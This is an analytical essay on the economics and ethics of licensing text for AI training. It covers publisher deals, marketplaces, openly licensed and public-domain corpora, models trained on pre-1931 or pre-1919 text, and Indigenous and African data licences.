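Factiva, Dow Jones's business-news database, has the widest language coverage. Dow Jones says Factiva's AI licensing agreements span nearly 4,000 sources in 29 languages. Factiva had been buying rights from publishers for years, so it could seek AI rights from publishers it already worked with instead of having to find and persuade thousands of new ones.

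### Why the money goes to large owners

A developer has reason to make a deal when:

value of the text + value of avoiding a lawsuit > cost of making the deal

The cost of handling a licensing deal depends little on how much text is for sale. Peukert, who studies digital markets, points out that negotiating a contract, integrating the content and auditing its use all require specialised staff. One more article adds almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of tokens, so a developer will usually pay only for a large collection.

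Suppose, using invented prices, that text is worth $1,000 per million tokens to a developer and that each contract costs the two sides $200,000 in total. The table bases the size of a national newspaper on a calculation by Matthew Sag, the law professor who filed a brief in the OpenAI litigation. He calculates that *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 47.5 million tokens a year.

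| Owner | Tokens | Value of the text | Left after the cost of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper, 50 years of articles | 2.4 billion | $2.4 million | $2.2 million |
| Regional newspaper, 20 years at a tenth of that output | 95 million | $95,000 | −$105,000 |
| Weekly paper in a small language, 20 years | 10 million | $10,000 | −$190,000 |
| Personal blog, 10 years | 1 million | $1,000 | −$199,000 |

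An archive needs at least 200 million tokens for anyone to gain from licensing it. The weekly paper may be the best record of its community's opinions, but a developer would have to value its text at twenty times the normal price to cover the cost of the paperwork.

The threat of a lawsuit changes the result for owners who can afford one. Suppose the regional newspaper has registered 10,000 articles with the US Copyright Office, and the developer estimates a 5% chance of losing a case and paying the usual minimum damages of $750 per article. The expected loss is $375,000, so a deal that removes this risk for less is worth making even if the developer has no use for the articles. The weekly paper probably hasn't registered anything and can't pay a lawyer, so it can't make that threat.

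There is some evidence that lawsuits can lead to licensing deals. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement (Tobitt 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). But a lawsuit often doesn't lead to a deal. OpenAI has around 20 licensing deals with publishers and is fighting a similar number of suits (Tobitt 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Almost the whole Danish news industry bargains as a single group, and it still has no deal with OpenAI. The group's chief executive told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI does not dispute having trained on Danish articles but will not pay for them. The group sued in February 2026.

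Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are in the worst position. They don't have lawyers, as big publishers do, and they have little to gain from exposure, which is what small publishers mostly want.

Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025) suggest in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing* that large AI companies might pay to license text that fair use would let them use for free, because this raises costs for smaller rivals. If paying became normal, a small developer would have to match those fees or leave the text out. Peukert worries that the same thing could happen even if nobody intends it, since one long contract can restrict access to decades of news reporting or user discussions.

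### Sag's argument that licensing cannot supply the internet

Sag (2025) argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that developers could never license everything they use, even though they have signed a few dozen deals, because too few owners hold clear rights to large collections and those who do have far too little text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Fifty publishers, each supplying fifty years of articles at the rate of *The New York Times*, would provide about 119 billion tokens, or 0.8% of that amount.

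Sag adds that even if there were enough licensed news to train a general-purpose model, it would be the wrong material, because such a model needs more variety than news can provide. He compares licensed news to the cherry on a sundae. The lack of variety is also a good reason to worry about which values a fully licensed corpus would contain, since professional publishers employ only a small and unusual part of the population.

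Prices also support his argument. Amazon reportedly pays *The New York Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year, according to CJR, a journalism magazine. Even if this bought 170 years of articles at the newspaper's current rate of publication, the lower figure would be about $2,500 per million tokens every year. At that price, 15 trillion tokens would cost around $37 billion a year. This suggests that Amazon is paying for more than a small addition to a huge corpus. It doesn't prove that licensing is unaffordable, because most web text would be far cheaper.

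Kaufman (2025), in *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing*, rejects the claim that licensing is impossible, noting that people made similar claims about photocopying. He works for the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences on behalf of many publishers at once. Sag doubts that such organisations have a mandate from the right owners, and says they could not divide the money fairly because nobody can trace which works influenced an answer.

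Sag's argument is convincing for the whole internet but less so for professional writing. Rights holders could accept all of his arithmetic and still ask developers to license newspapers, journals and books while using abandoned blogs for free. Negotiating with a few thousand publishers would be slow and expensive, though much easier than finding everyone who ever posted online. Many small publishers' work would still be worth less than the cost of a contract.

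### Deals for training and deals for live access

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has sold different things to three AI companies. In 2023 it agreed to license part of its archive to OpenAI. In 2025 Google announced that the AP would provide a real-time feed for Gemini. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed a deal with the AP just before the American midterm elections in November 2026, its first known paid deal with a digital news publisher. Claude used the AP's polling data to answer questions on election night. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Anthropic also licensed the archive.

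A licence to train on an archive can change what a model learns. Live access lets a model read articles while answering but doesn't change its weights, so the model retains nothing from an article after the conversation ends unless the company later trains on that article. Live access can still affect the opinions in an answer, because a model summarising one newspaper's report may repeat its emphasis. But that effect is limited to that answer, and the company can quickly switch to another source.

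The market is moving towards live access. Kelly counted 2 live-access deals in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026, out of a projected 36 deals of all kinds. In September he still thought that training was the main emphasis in 40% to 50% of deals. Both figures can be right because one contract can cover live access and training. Amazon's deal with *The New York Times*, for example, lets Amazon show summaries in products such as Alexa and train its models on the articles.

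Even some deals that appear to cover training may mostly cover access. Sag describes OpenAI's contracts with News Corp and Axel Springer as payment for access to paywalled articles and for showing users summaries of them. The number of deals is therefore a poor measure of how much text went into pretraining corpora.

#### Do paying companies favour the publishers they pay?

If licensing deals lead AI products to cite a publisher more often, they could shape which outlets people hear from, regardless of their effect on the model. Press Ranger, which distributes press releases, and OtterlyAI, which sells software for monitoring AI search, studied 129.3 million citations across seven AI products. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, reports that pages from publishers with OpenAI deals averaged 10.2 citations each on ChatGPT in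 June 2026, compared with 6.9 for pages from publishers without one.

This is weak evidence that the deals caused the difference. OpenAI mostly signs famous English-language publishers, which chatbots might cite often even without a deal. The same publishers had 46% more citations per page across all seven products, nearly as large a lead as on ChatGPT alone, which suggests that general prominence explains much of the gap. Publishers with Google deals did slightly worse than others on Google's AI Overviews, and Perplexity's partners did no better than other publishers on Perplexity. Two companies that profit from interest in AI visibility produced the study, which covers a single month and does not describe how they chose the unlicensed publishers.

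Its figures are also weak evidence about political or moral views, because best-of lists, buying guides and product reviews received 46.9% of the citations to licensed publishers.

Citations are a poor measure of a source's influence on an answer. Pachal cites one study which found that about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves appear in its final answers, and another which found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit to understand a topic but rarely credits the site. An uncited forum thread could affect the tone of an answer more than a newspaper that the answer cites.

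Publishers hoped that deals would at least bring readers, and at first users did click through to licensed publishers much more often. According to Brookings, that advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025, while click-through rates from AI systems fell sixfold.

Brookings argues that companies should not price training and live access separately, because a model could not summarise today's article without the skills it learned from millions of old ones. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026), from the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, takes up the same argument. The argument is reasonable as a point about fairness, but the two uses need separating when the question is which values end up in a model, because a publisher may earn millions from live access while contributing nothing new to what the model learned.

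### Marketplaces and payment by use

Marketplaces try to make small deals worthwhile by replacing negotiation with a standard price. In the example above, if joining one cost each owner $500, the weekly paper could sell its $10,000 archive and even the blogger would make a small profit.

TollBit was one of the earliest companies to let websites charge AI crawlers. It sends crawlers to a paywall where they can pay the website's price or leave (*pay-per-crawl*), and says that more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its technology. Cloudflare began offering something similar in 2025. In July 2026 it switched to paying publishers only when their content contributes to an answer, with two small AI search companies as its first partners. Google and Microsoft are testing similar systems. In November, Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licensing scheme. Deck (2026) reports in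 *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that publishers in the scheme may earn less when an AI product uses their content only to check a fact.

Publishers can have several kinds of contract. Digiday reported that Neil Vogel, who runs the magazine group People Inc., described its Microsoft arrangement to investors as "a la carte" and its OpenAI deal as "all you can eat". A developer with a flat-fee deal pays nothing extra to use an obscure article, whereas one that pays for each use has a reason to use fewer or cheaper sources.

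Paying by use also favors publishers that cover what people ask about. A local paper in a language with few speakers would earn money only when somebody asked a question its articles could answer, and few people would ask if the AI product worked badly in that language. Because these systems pay for the use of articles in answers rather than in training, even a successful one might do little to bring unusual viewpoints into a training corpus.

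Everyone who sells text to AI companies struggles to compete with copies taken without payment. AI data brokers crawl the web and sell what they find, usually without paying the people who wrote it. One broker, Exa, charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages, so 95,000 articles from a regional newspaper would cost $95. The share of AI bots getting around websites' voluntary restrictions also rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months, according to the Open Markets Institute. Small publishers without good technical defences will find it hardest to charge for their text.

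### Platforms that sell their users' posts

Reddit, a collection of forums on nearly every subject, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, both sell access to text their users wrote. Reddit reportedly earns $60 million a year from a deal with Google, according to Leidig and Hyde in *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*. It also has a deal with OpenAI.

Sag explains that Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts and give the company a broad right to use the posts and license them for AI training. Reddit therefore could not sue a developer for infringing that copyright. It can instead sell access through a reliable data feed, which spares the buyer from scraping the site and arguing about its terms of service. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, has six deals on Kelly's list although anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text for free, so its customers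 must also be paying largely for convenience.

Sales of forum posts probably have more effect on models' values than most news deals do. Stack Overflow's text is largely technical, but Reddit contains unedited arguments about divorce, religion, money and how to treat one's parents. A deal keeps these arguments in the training data of companies that pay, while smaller developers lose them if the platform blocks everyone else.

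Users have little say in these sales. Someone who dislikes AI training can stop posting, but cannot refuse the sale of a particular post and receives no share of the money. The terms users accepted give the platform a legal right to sell, but this is weak consent, especially from people who posted years before anyone was buying text to train chatbots.

Other owners have involved their writers more. Cambridge University Press wrote to 20,000 authors asking them to opt in to AI licensing, according to a news report cited in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026). *Le Monde* shares 25% of its AI revenue with its journalists, according to a list of deals in *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025). Asking every author is fairer than relying on a platform's blanket permission, which brings in all its users' opinions without asking them. But it also produces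 a smaller archive, because some authors have died, changed address or don't reply.

### The rights holders' case

Owners argue for payment partly because they want the money. They also have three arguments that bear directly on whose values a model learns.

#### Consent matters in itself

Kaufman argues that training generally requires the author's express and voluntary consent, and that an author who did the work should decide how others use it. On this view, making a model more representative does not justify taking the text. A religious community may not want a chatbot imitating its teachers, and a poet may object to helping build a machine that writes poems. If they refuse, their absence from the corpus is their own choice, and it would be strange to call respecting that choice an injustice to them.

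That argument is strongest when the writer is the one who refuses. In most of the known deals, a company decides for its writers. A newspaper's owner can sell columns by people who hate AI, or withhold the work of people who would gladly have a model trained on it. Licensing therefore protects writers' consent only as far as their contracts with the owner do.

#### Payment keeps people writing

Models need new human writing, and somebody has to pay for most of the professional kind. Kaufman quotes the Supreme Court's remark that such payments give artists an incentive to create. He also warns that models can get worse when they train on AI-generated text, which is becoming more common online. According to a European Parliament study cited by Brookings, creators tend to produce less once they discover that AI companies have used their work without paying.

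The sums are large enough to matter to some publishers. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times* of London, gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI and up to $50 million from Meta. Together, these fees are only about 1% of its revenue at the latest quarterly rate, but nearly all of the money is profit because the articles already exist. The fees before tax equal more than a tenth of the company's net income.

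It is unclear whether News Corp will spend the money on reporters. Leidig and Hyde write that many experts fear smaller publications and freelancers will struggle while big publishers collect fees. This argument is even harder to make for academic publishing. Taylor & Francis got about $10 million for giving Microsoft access to journals and textbooks, but universities, not publishers, usually pay the people who write journal articles. The fee may help keep a journal going without giving scholars a reason to write more.

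Payment plausibly sustains professional writing, but the present deals mostly sustain owners that were already large. AI companies pay nothing to the local papers and minority-language outlets whose closure would most narrow the range of views.

#### Buyers will look for text they lack

The most hopeful argument is that competition will make developers seek out unusual text. Kaufman says companies training AI want to license material that isn't available online, since nobody gains an advantage by training on the same text as everyone else. If so, a publisher with text in a language that models handle badly would have something valuable to sell.

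Recent deals give this some support. Meta is launching its AI assistant, Muse, in more countries, and Davies points out that each new country brings users who ask about local news, sport and politics. Meta has responded by paying publishers in those countries, now including *Le Monde* in France and News Corp's British titles. OpenAI has also made deals outside the English-speaking world, in Brazil.

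But companies appear to choose text that helps them win customers rather than text that fills gaps in their training data. Muse launched in Britain just before Black Friday with shopping partners including Marks & Spencer, and one consultant told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. A language with few wealthy speakers offers much less of that business, even if models have been trained on very little text in it. A company that needs only one good source of national news also has little reason to pay the second-largest newspaper, let alone a village weekly whose views differ from those of the big papers.

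## Models trained only on openly licensed or out-of-copyright text

A developer who won't pay for text or risk a lawsuit can train on two kinds of writing. Works in the *public domain* have no copyright, usually because it has expired or, in the United States, because a federal employee wrote them. The owner of *openly licensed* text, of which Wikipedia is the best-known example, has given everyone permission to use, change and share it for any purpose. A licence that forbids commercial use is not open in this sense.

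Three teams have assembled large corpora under roughly this rule. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes 8 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources. *Common Corpus* contains about 2 trillion tokens in dozens of languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt et al., 2025) describes a collection of 154.56 billion tokens of German.

### What open text contains

The table shows what share of each corpus's tokens comes from each type of source. The Common Pile shares are for the mix the team used to train its models, in which it repeated some sources and cut others.

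| Kind of text | Common Pile | Common Corpus | German Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-copyright books and newspapers | 2% | 44% | 80% |
| Scientific papers | 34% | 14% | under 1% |
| Code and programmers' discussions | 20% | 14% | under 1% |
| Government, law, patents and company filings | 8% | 20% | 4% |
| Wikis, question-and-answer sites and transcribed speech | 24% | 4% | 14% |
| Other | 12% | 3% | none |

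Official, technical and scholarly writing dominates this text. Many journals now publish under open licences, so research papers make up a third of Common Pile's mix. Far more of these papers are in medicine than in the humanities. In the largest collection, 2.4 million of about 6.3 million papers are medical, and there are roughly 89 medical papers for every one in philosophy. Patents are the largest source by volume after cleaning, but the mix includes only a quarter of them because their wording is so repetitive.

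None of Common Pile's 30 sources is devoted to recent fiction, probably because few novelists who hope to sell a book will let anyone copy it. Recent news is almost as scarce. Twenty outlets supply 0.04% of the training mix, even with their articles repeated six times. The outlets include Agenzia Fides, a Catholic missionary news agency; Tasnim, an Iranian agency close to the Revolutionary Guards; Meduza, which Russian journalists run from exile; and fact-checking sites in India and Zimbabwe. Open licences favour outlets with a cause, because these care more about spreading their articles than selling them. This bias can hardly affect a model much at 0.04% of the text, but it would matter more if a developer tried to fix the shortage by repeating the same twenty outlets more often.

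Common Pile's mix also contains little everyday talk. Question-and-answer sites from the Stack Exchange network supply 13% of it, but much of that is about technical problems. Transcripts from about 2,000 YouTube channels make up less than 0.5%, though they cover more than 470,000 hours of video, including lectures, reviews and personal video diaries.

An open licence doesn't guarantee that a developer can get the text. Stack Exchange used to post complete copies of its sites to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, but stopped in July 2024. Kandpal and colleagues found that Stack Exchange's new export tool leaves out many questions, so they had to piece the collection together from older copies.

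Checking licences carefully can narrow the range further. People often upload other people's work under an open licence they had no right to grant, which is called *licence laundering*. Kandpal and colleagues therefore rejected YouTube Commons, a ready-made collection of about 2 million video transcripts, and chose channels by hand. German Commons includes YouTube Commons, which supplies 9.4% of its text. A stricter reading of the rules would remove its largest source of informal language. Some of those transcripts are automatic translations, so part of this informal German probably comes from people who were speaking another language.

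### Languages and centuries

About 48% of Common Corpus is English, 14% French and 6% German. Latin is fifth, with 36 billion tokens, two and a half times as many as Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Persian and Vietnamese combined. European and American libraries have scanned many Latin books, which are out of copyright.

Maltese has 3.6 billion tokens in this corpus, almost eight times as many as Hindi, although Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and Maltese has about half a million. The European Union publishes its laws in Maltese and lets people reuse them. A model trained on this corpus would probably learn Maltese mainly from regulations and learn very little about how Maltese families argue at home.

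Copyright terms also give each language a different cutoff date. In the United States, copyright in older works generally lasts 95 years from publication. In most of Europe it lasts until 70 years after the author's death, and death dates are hard to check for millions of obscure writers. Common Corpus therefore includes only works published before 1884 in many of its European collections, including the Dutch, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Czech ones. Every book in those collections was published before 1893, when New Zealand became the first country to let women vote in national elections.

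Those collections make up a large share of the corpus's text in some languages. The pre-1884 books supply roughly three-quarters of its Italian and half of its Polish. Much of the rest is likely to be EU documents, Wikipedia and research. A model could therefore learn Italian from nineteenth-century literature and twenty-first-century administrative documents, with almost nothing written for ordinary readers between those periods.

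Nearly half of German Commons is news, but very little of it is recent. Its largest source covers newspapers from 1671 to 1994, limited to issues now in the public domain. The only source of current news, the volunteer-written site Wikinews, supplies 0.01% of the corpus. Gienapp and colleagues warn that the corpus leans towards the past and formal writing by institutions, contains little Swiss, Austrian or Low German, and probably has a Western Protestant slant.

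By contrast, Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. Their estimate excludes old books and some other sources whose dates are unreliable, and it uses the collection's size before cleaning, when 63% of it was computer code. A model can learn little from recent code about what people now think about marriage or immigration.

### How the models perform

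Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens from Common Pile. They compared it with models of the same size, including Meta's first Llama model, released in 2023, that other developers had trained on the same amount of mostly unlicensed text.

| Test | Comma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| School and professional knowledge (MMLU) | 42.4% | 34.8% |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 36.5% | 19.9% |
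| Reasoning about social situations (SIQA) | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| Practical knowledge of physical objects (PIQA) | 70.8% | 77.2% |
| Choosing how an everyday description continues (HellaSwag) | 62.6% | 76.2% |
| Average of eleven tests | 54.7% | 53.4% |

Comma's average score is similar to those of the comparison models, but it did much better on academic questions and programming and much worse on HellaSwag, which tests the completion of everyday descriptions. Its developers cite earlier research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sport, which are scarce in Common Pile.

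Comma did as well as Llama on questions about social situations, such as why someone acted as they did or how others would feel. Encyclopedias, old novels and question-and-answer sites may contain enough about human motives for a model to answer multiple-choice questions about them. Comma's gap in everyday knowledge seems to be more about activities than relationships.

Comma and Llama also differ in more than their training text. In a better-controlled experiment, the team trained identical small models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on FineWeb, the collection of cleaned web pages, averaged 43.7% on seven tests, compared with 40.8% for Common Pile and 37.6% for Common Corpus. On HellaSwag, Common Pile was more than eight points behind FineWeb, so the shortage of everyday text probably explains much of Comma's weakness there.

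The Common Corpus team's models show a similar contrast between grammar and everyday knowledge. The larger one, with 1.2 billion parameters, chose the grammatical sentence 79.7% of the time in a multilingual test, almost the same as Google's slightly smaller Gemma 3 (79.9%). On a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short everyday story, it scored 52.6%, barely better than guessing between the two options, while Gemma scored 59.4%. But OLMo, an open model of about the same size trained mostly on English web text, scored even lower (51.7%), so old books can't fully explain the weak result.

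The larger problem for developers is the limited supply of open text. After cleaning, Common Pile has about 460 billion tokens of distinct text, judging by the ratio of bytes to tokens in the training mix. The team reached 1 trillion by repeating the sources it thought were best. A second version of Comma was trained on 2 trillion tokens, with some sources repeated up to 16 times. It averaged 57.4%, slightly better than Llama 2 (55.8%). Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 71.3%. Models trained on open text can match the small models of 2023, but nobody has shown that open text is enough to train a leading model today.

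These scores would not reveal whether Comma's moral or political views differ from Llama's.

### Talkie, a model that stops in 1930

In Levendowski's 2018 article, a teenager questions an imaginary assistant trained only on out-of-copyright books. A similar model now exists. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, magazines, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. They chose that cutoff because American works published through 1930 are now in the public domain.

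Talkie's developers also trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computing power, but on FineWeb. Talkie did worse than this model on average. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge. The two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic.

Some of the remaining gap comes from scanning errors rather than the age of the ideas. The software that converts photographs of old pages into text makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the raw output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. A developer who relies on old books therefore loses some of their content, even when the law allows the use of all of it.

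The cutoff also doesn't exclude all later information. Talkie can give information about the Second World War and the division of Germany, presumably because some documents in its training data had the wrong date or a modern introduction.

Post-training also makes Talkie's opinions harder to interpret. To turn Talkie into a conversation partner, the developers first trained it on examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing. Then they had one of Anthropic's current Claude models judge its answers, and finally they trained it on conversations with another. They acknowledge that this made Talkie behave in some modern ways; an earlier, smaller version answered in bulleted lists after the process. The chat version's opinions may therefore reflect Claude's influence as well as the views of 1930, which makes them weaker evidence about old text than the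 base model's opinions would be.

The twins share a design and a computing budget, so they could offer a clean test of whether old text changes a model's values. Levine and colleagues compared the twins' abilities but not their moral or political opinions. Even if the twins' opinions did differ, the difference might reflect who got into print rather than when they wrote, because printed books and web pages differ in register as well as age.

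#### What people made of Talkie's moral judgements

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked Talkie for moral judgements, mainly to find out how people would react to them. They started with about 420 old survey questions from Gallup and the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, and chose 12 that would have made sense before 1930 and that people still ask. One, from 1936, was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence, and the model had to call the situation good, bad or neither and give a reason.

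In one study, 240 people in Britain and the United States were randomly assigned to either Talkie or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Participants talked to their model and tried to predict four of its judgements, with feedback after each attempt. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

At first, both groups thought people cared more about these things a century ago than people do today. After talking to Talkie, participants lowered their average rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66, and the perceived moral decline disappeared. Participants who talked to GPT-5.5 lowered that rating only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today barely changed in either group.

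Participants evidently found Talkie's judgements less kind or good than they had expected from the past, and a model trained on web text did not have that effect. But the experiment measured participants' reactions, not how far Talkie's opinions were from those of people in 1930. The researchers also chose one answer per question in advance. They asked each model repeatedly, discarded answers that were incoherent or too hard to guess, and favoured the position the model took most often, so participants never saw how much its answers varied.

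Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to such a model cannot establish what people of the time believed, and that Talkie and GPT-5.5 also differ in style and ability. Talkie's twin would have been a closer match than GPT-5.5 if its developers had given it the same post-training as Talkie.

### Prejudice in Polish text from before 1919

Kocur (2026) did something similar for Polish in *Wieszcz-XIX*, with much smaller models. The training corpus has 6.7 billion tokens of text published between 1800 and 1918, mostly newspaper and magazine issues. The largest model has 349 million parameters and had no post-training. TypewriterLM is a larger model of the same kind for English. Kocur reports that it has 7.24 billion parameters and a training corpus of 54 billion tokens from before 1913.

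When asked about an event after its cutoff, the Polish model answers as if the event belonged to its own period. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it gives 1896 and describes a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dates Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently interpreting the EU as a union of royal houses. A cutoff can therefore lead a model to misinterpret what a question refers to, even when the words are familiar from its training text.

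Kocur also prompted the models with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a common newspaper topic at the time. The middle-sized model, with 107 million parameters, produced a stock antisemitic figure of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest wrote what looked like a sober analysis of population, but its numbers were invented and contradictory. Because the phrase was likely to draw out prejudice, these answers show that the models learned this way of writing, but they don't show how often the models would use it.

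A second test used 2,577 passages that the largest model wrote from neutral prompts, which named no national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 320 of them (12.4%). Kocur alone read 32 of the 320, chosen at random, and judged three to be prejudiced. If the rest are similar, about 1.2% of all the neutral passages are prejudiced, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. A word list picked out the 320 passages, so the test would have missed any prejudice that doesn't name its target.

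Even a rate of 1% would matter for a product with millions of users, but it is far lower than the answer about Galicia might suggest. Most of what people printed in 1900 was about prices, weddings, trains and the weather.

Kocur also asked five current language models to judge an earlier set of 301 flagged passages using the same written criterion. Their estimates of how many were prejudiced differed by a factor of 6.3. This casts doubt on a reassuring result for German Commons, where an automatic classifier rated none of about 385,000 paragraphs toxic. German newspapers and books from before 1900 surely contained some contempt for Jews, women or colonised peoples. Perhaps few paragraphs contain it, or perhaps the classifier misses hostility in polite, old-fashioned prose.

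Library access, as well as copyright, helped determine which old Polish text the model learned from. The Polish National Library has the best collection of newspapers from the period, but its server refused requests for the scanned text when Kocur was collecting it. About four-fifths of the corpus comes instead from the Jagiellonian Library in Kraków, so how the corpus represents the views of other regions depends on what that library kept and scanned.

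### Old text in a modern corpus

Talkie and the Polish models show the effects of training on old text alone, because their developers worked hard to remove anything newer. Kocur deleted every document that contained words such as "Gestapo". A company building a commercial model from open text would instead add as much modern writing as it could find.

Kandpal and colleagues reduced the share of old books in Common Pile from about 7% after cleaning to 2%. They used some of the old-book collections at only a quarter of their size and repeated most of the research papers six times. They set these weights partly by training a small model on each large source and scoring it on standard tests. The weights weren't chosen for moral reasons, but they reduced the share of text likely to contain the attitudes of 1900. Common Pile also includes modern encyclopedias, so a model trained on it would learn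 the words that Levendowski's imaginary assistant lacked.

Developers working in other languages have less room to do this. Four-fifths of the text in German Commons is old print. Repeating the modern fifth four times would bring the old share down to about half. But nearly half of the modern text is YouTube subtitles, so people who post openly licensed videos would then supply about a quarter of the training text. Like the newspaper editors of 1900, they are not a cross-section of German speakers.

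## Licences written by minority-language and Indigenous communities

An open licence gives everyone the same permission, from a village school to Google. Some communities whose languages have little text think this leaves them worse off, because a large company can turn the text into a product long before they can. A few have written their own licences, with terms that depend on who the users are or how they plan to use the text.

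These licences are based on *Indigenous data sovereignty*, the principle that a people should govern the data that comes from it under its own rules. Copyright law is poorly suited to this. Anderson and Christen point out in *Chuck a copyright on it* that copyright requires individual authors and original works, and a story that a tribe has passed down for centuries meets neither requirement. A researcher who records an elder telling the story owns the copyright in the recording, according to *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*.

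### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a radio station in the far north of New Zealand and belongs to five Māori tribes. It holds thousands of hours of recordings, many of them interviews with elders who speak the region's dialect of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Transcribing them by hand was slow, so Te Hiku built its own speech-recognition software. The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku gathered hundreds of hours of speech for the software in ten days, then had to fend off corporations that wanted the recordings.

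*Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. Te Hiku's own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), explains that under the licence Te Hiku acts as the data's guardian rather than its owner, manages the data by Māori custom and returns any benefit to the people the data came from. It considers each request for access instead of releasing the Māori data openly. It argues that most Māori lack the resources to profit from open technology, so by publishing everything "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

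Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that outsiders who want to connect to the system behind Te Hiku's pronunciation app must sign a binding agreement that prohibits surveillance, mining Māori data and building Māori corpora. The ban on building corpora matters for AI training because, without it, a company could use Te Hiku's software to transcribe other Māori broadcasts and produce the kind of text that Te Hiku does not release openly.

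In return, the community gets tools that no large company had offered it. By 2022 these included fast transcription, live pronunciation feedback and a synthetic Māori voice, according to *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* by Te Hiku's chief technology officer, Mahelona (2022). Mahelona also listed $15 million in funding, which few communities of this size could raise. The licence has spread a little. A New Zealand government lab uses it by default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission (Digital.govt.nz, *sharing cultural content made with the lab*).

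### Two licences for African languages

Two legal researchers, Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License in consultation with African language communities. Its terms, which Tarkowski (2026) describes in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, depend on the user's country. All users must credit the source and share any adapted dataset on the same terms. Users in countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income have no further obligations. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit chosen by the dataset's provider, which could be money, computing power, training or a role in building the product.

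As of April 2026, one dataset used the Nwulite Obodo licence. It contains recordings of Dholuo, a language with about five million speakers in Kenya. People who helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. The licence doesn't specify how benefit-sharing should work in practice. Tarkowski finds no general limit on commercial use, but CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary from a Kenyan law centre, describes commercial use as restricted to certain markets.

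Dividing the world by national income has the odd result that China's largest AI companies would owe nothing, because the World Bank does not class China as a high-income country, while a small university in Portugal would have to negotiate.

Lelapa AI, a South African company, adapted the idea to favour African companies. Under the terms set out in *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025), anyone may use the data for research. Commercial users need a separate licence, and those that aren't African must pay a fee. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but Africans hold the largest share. All the income must fund more recordings in isiXhosa or, by agreement, another African language, and so pays the wages of speakers and transcribers.

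The first Esethu dataset contains ten hours of recordings of eight people reading a South African government magazine aloud in isiXhosa. Training an existing speech-recognition model on it reduced the share of wrong words from 35.6% to 31.0%, a useful gain, though the test recordings came from only two people.

Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year, but their stated assumptions don't seem to support this. Monthly income starts at 1% of what the original dataset cost and grows by 20% each quarter, which adds up to about 16% of the original cost over a year. At the same cost per hour, that would pay for fewer than two more hours. The framework may still work, but it would need grants or far more paying customers than they assume.

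Neither African dataset is likely to change the opinions a model expresses by much. Recordings of a government magazine read aloud teach a model how isiXhosa sounds, but very little about what its speakers disagree on. A model could learn far more about how people think from Te Hiku's interviews with elders, but Te Hiku does not offer them openly for training.

#### Whether developers have to obey

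If American courts decide that training is fair use, a developer with a lawful copy of a dataset might be free to ignore licence conditions that rest on copyright alone. Singapore's copyright exception even overrides contracts. Te Hiku is in a better position because it decides each request for its data itself and knows who has signed an agreement to use its software.

Apart from licensing, the law gives communities little help. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective rights. The UN declaration on Indigenous peoples affirms their right to control their cultural heritage, but Māori cannot readily enforce that right against a company.

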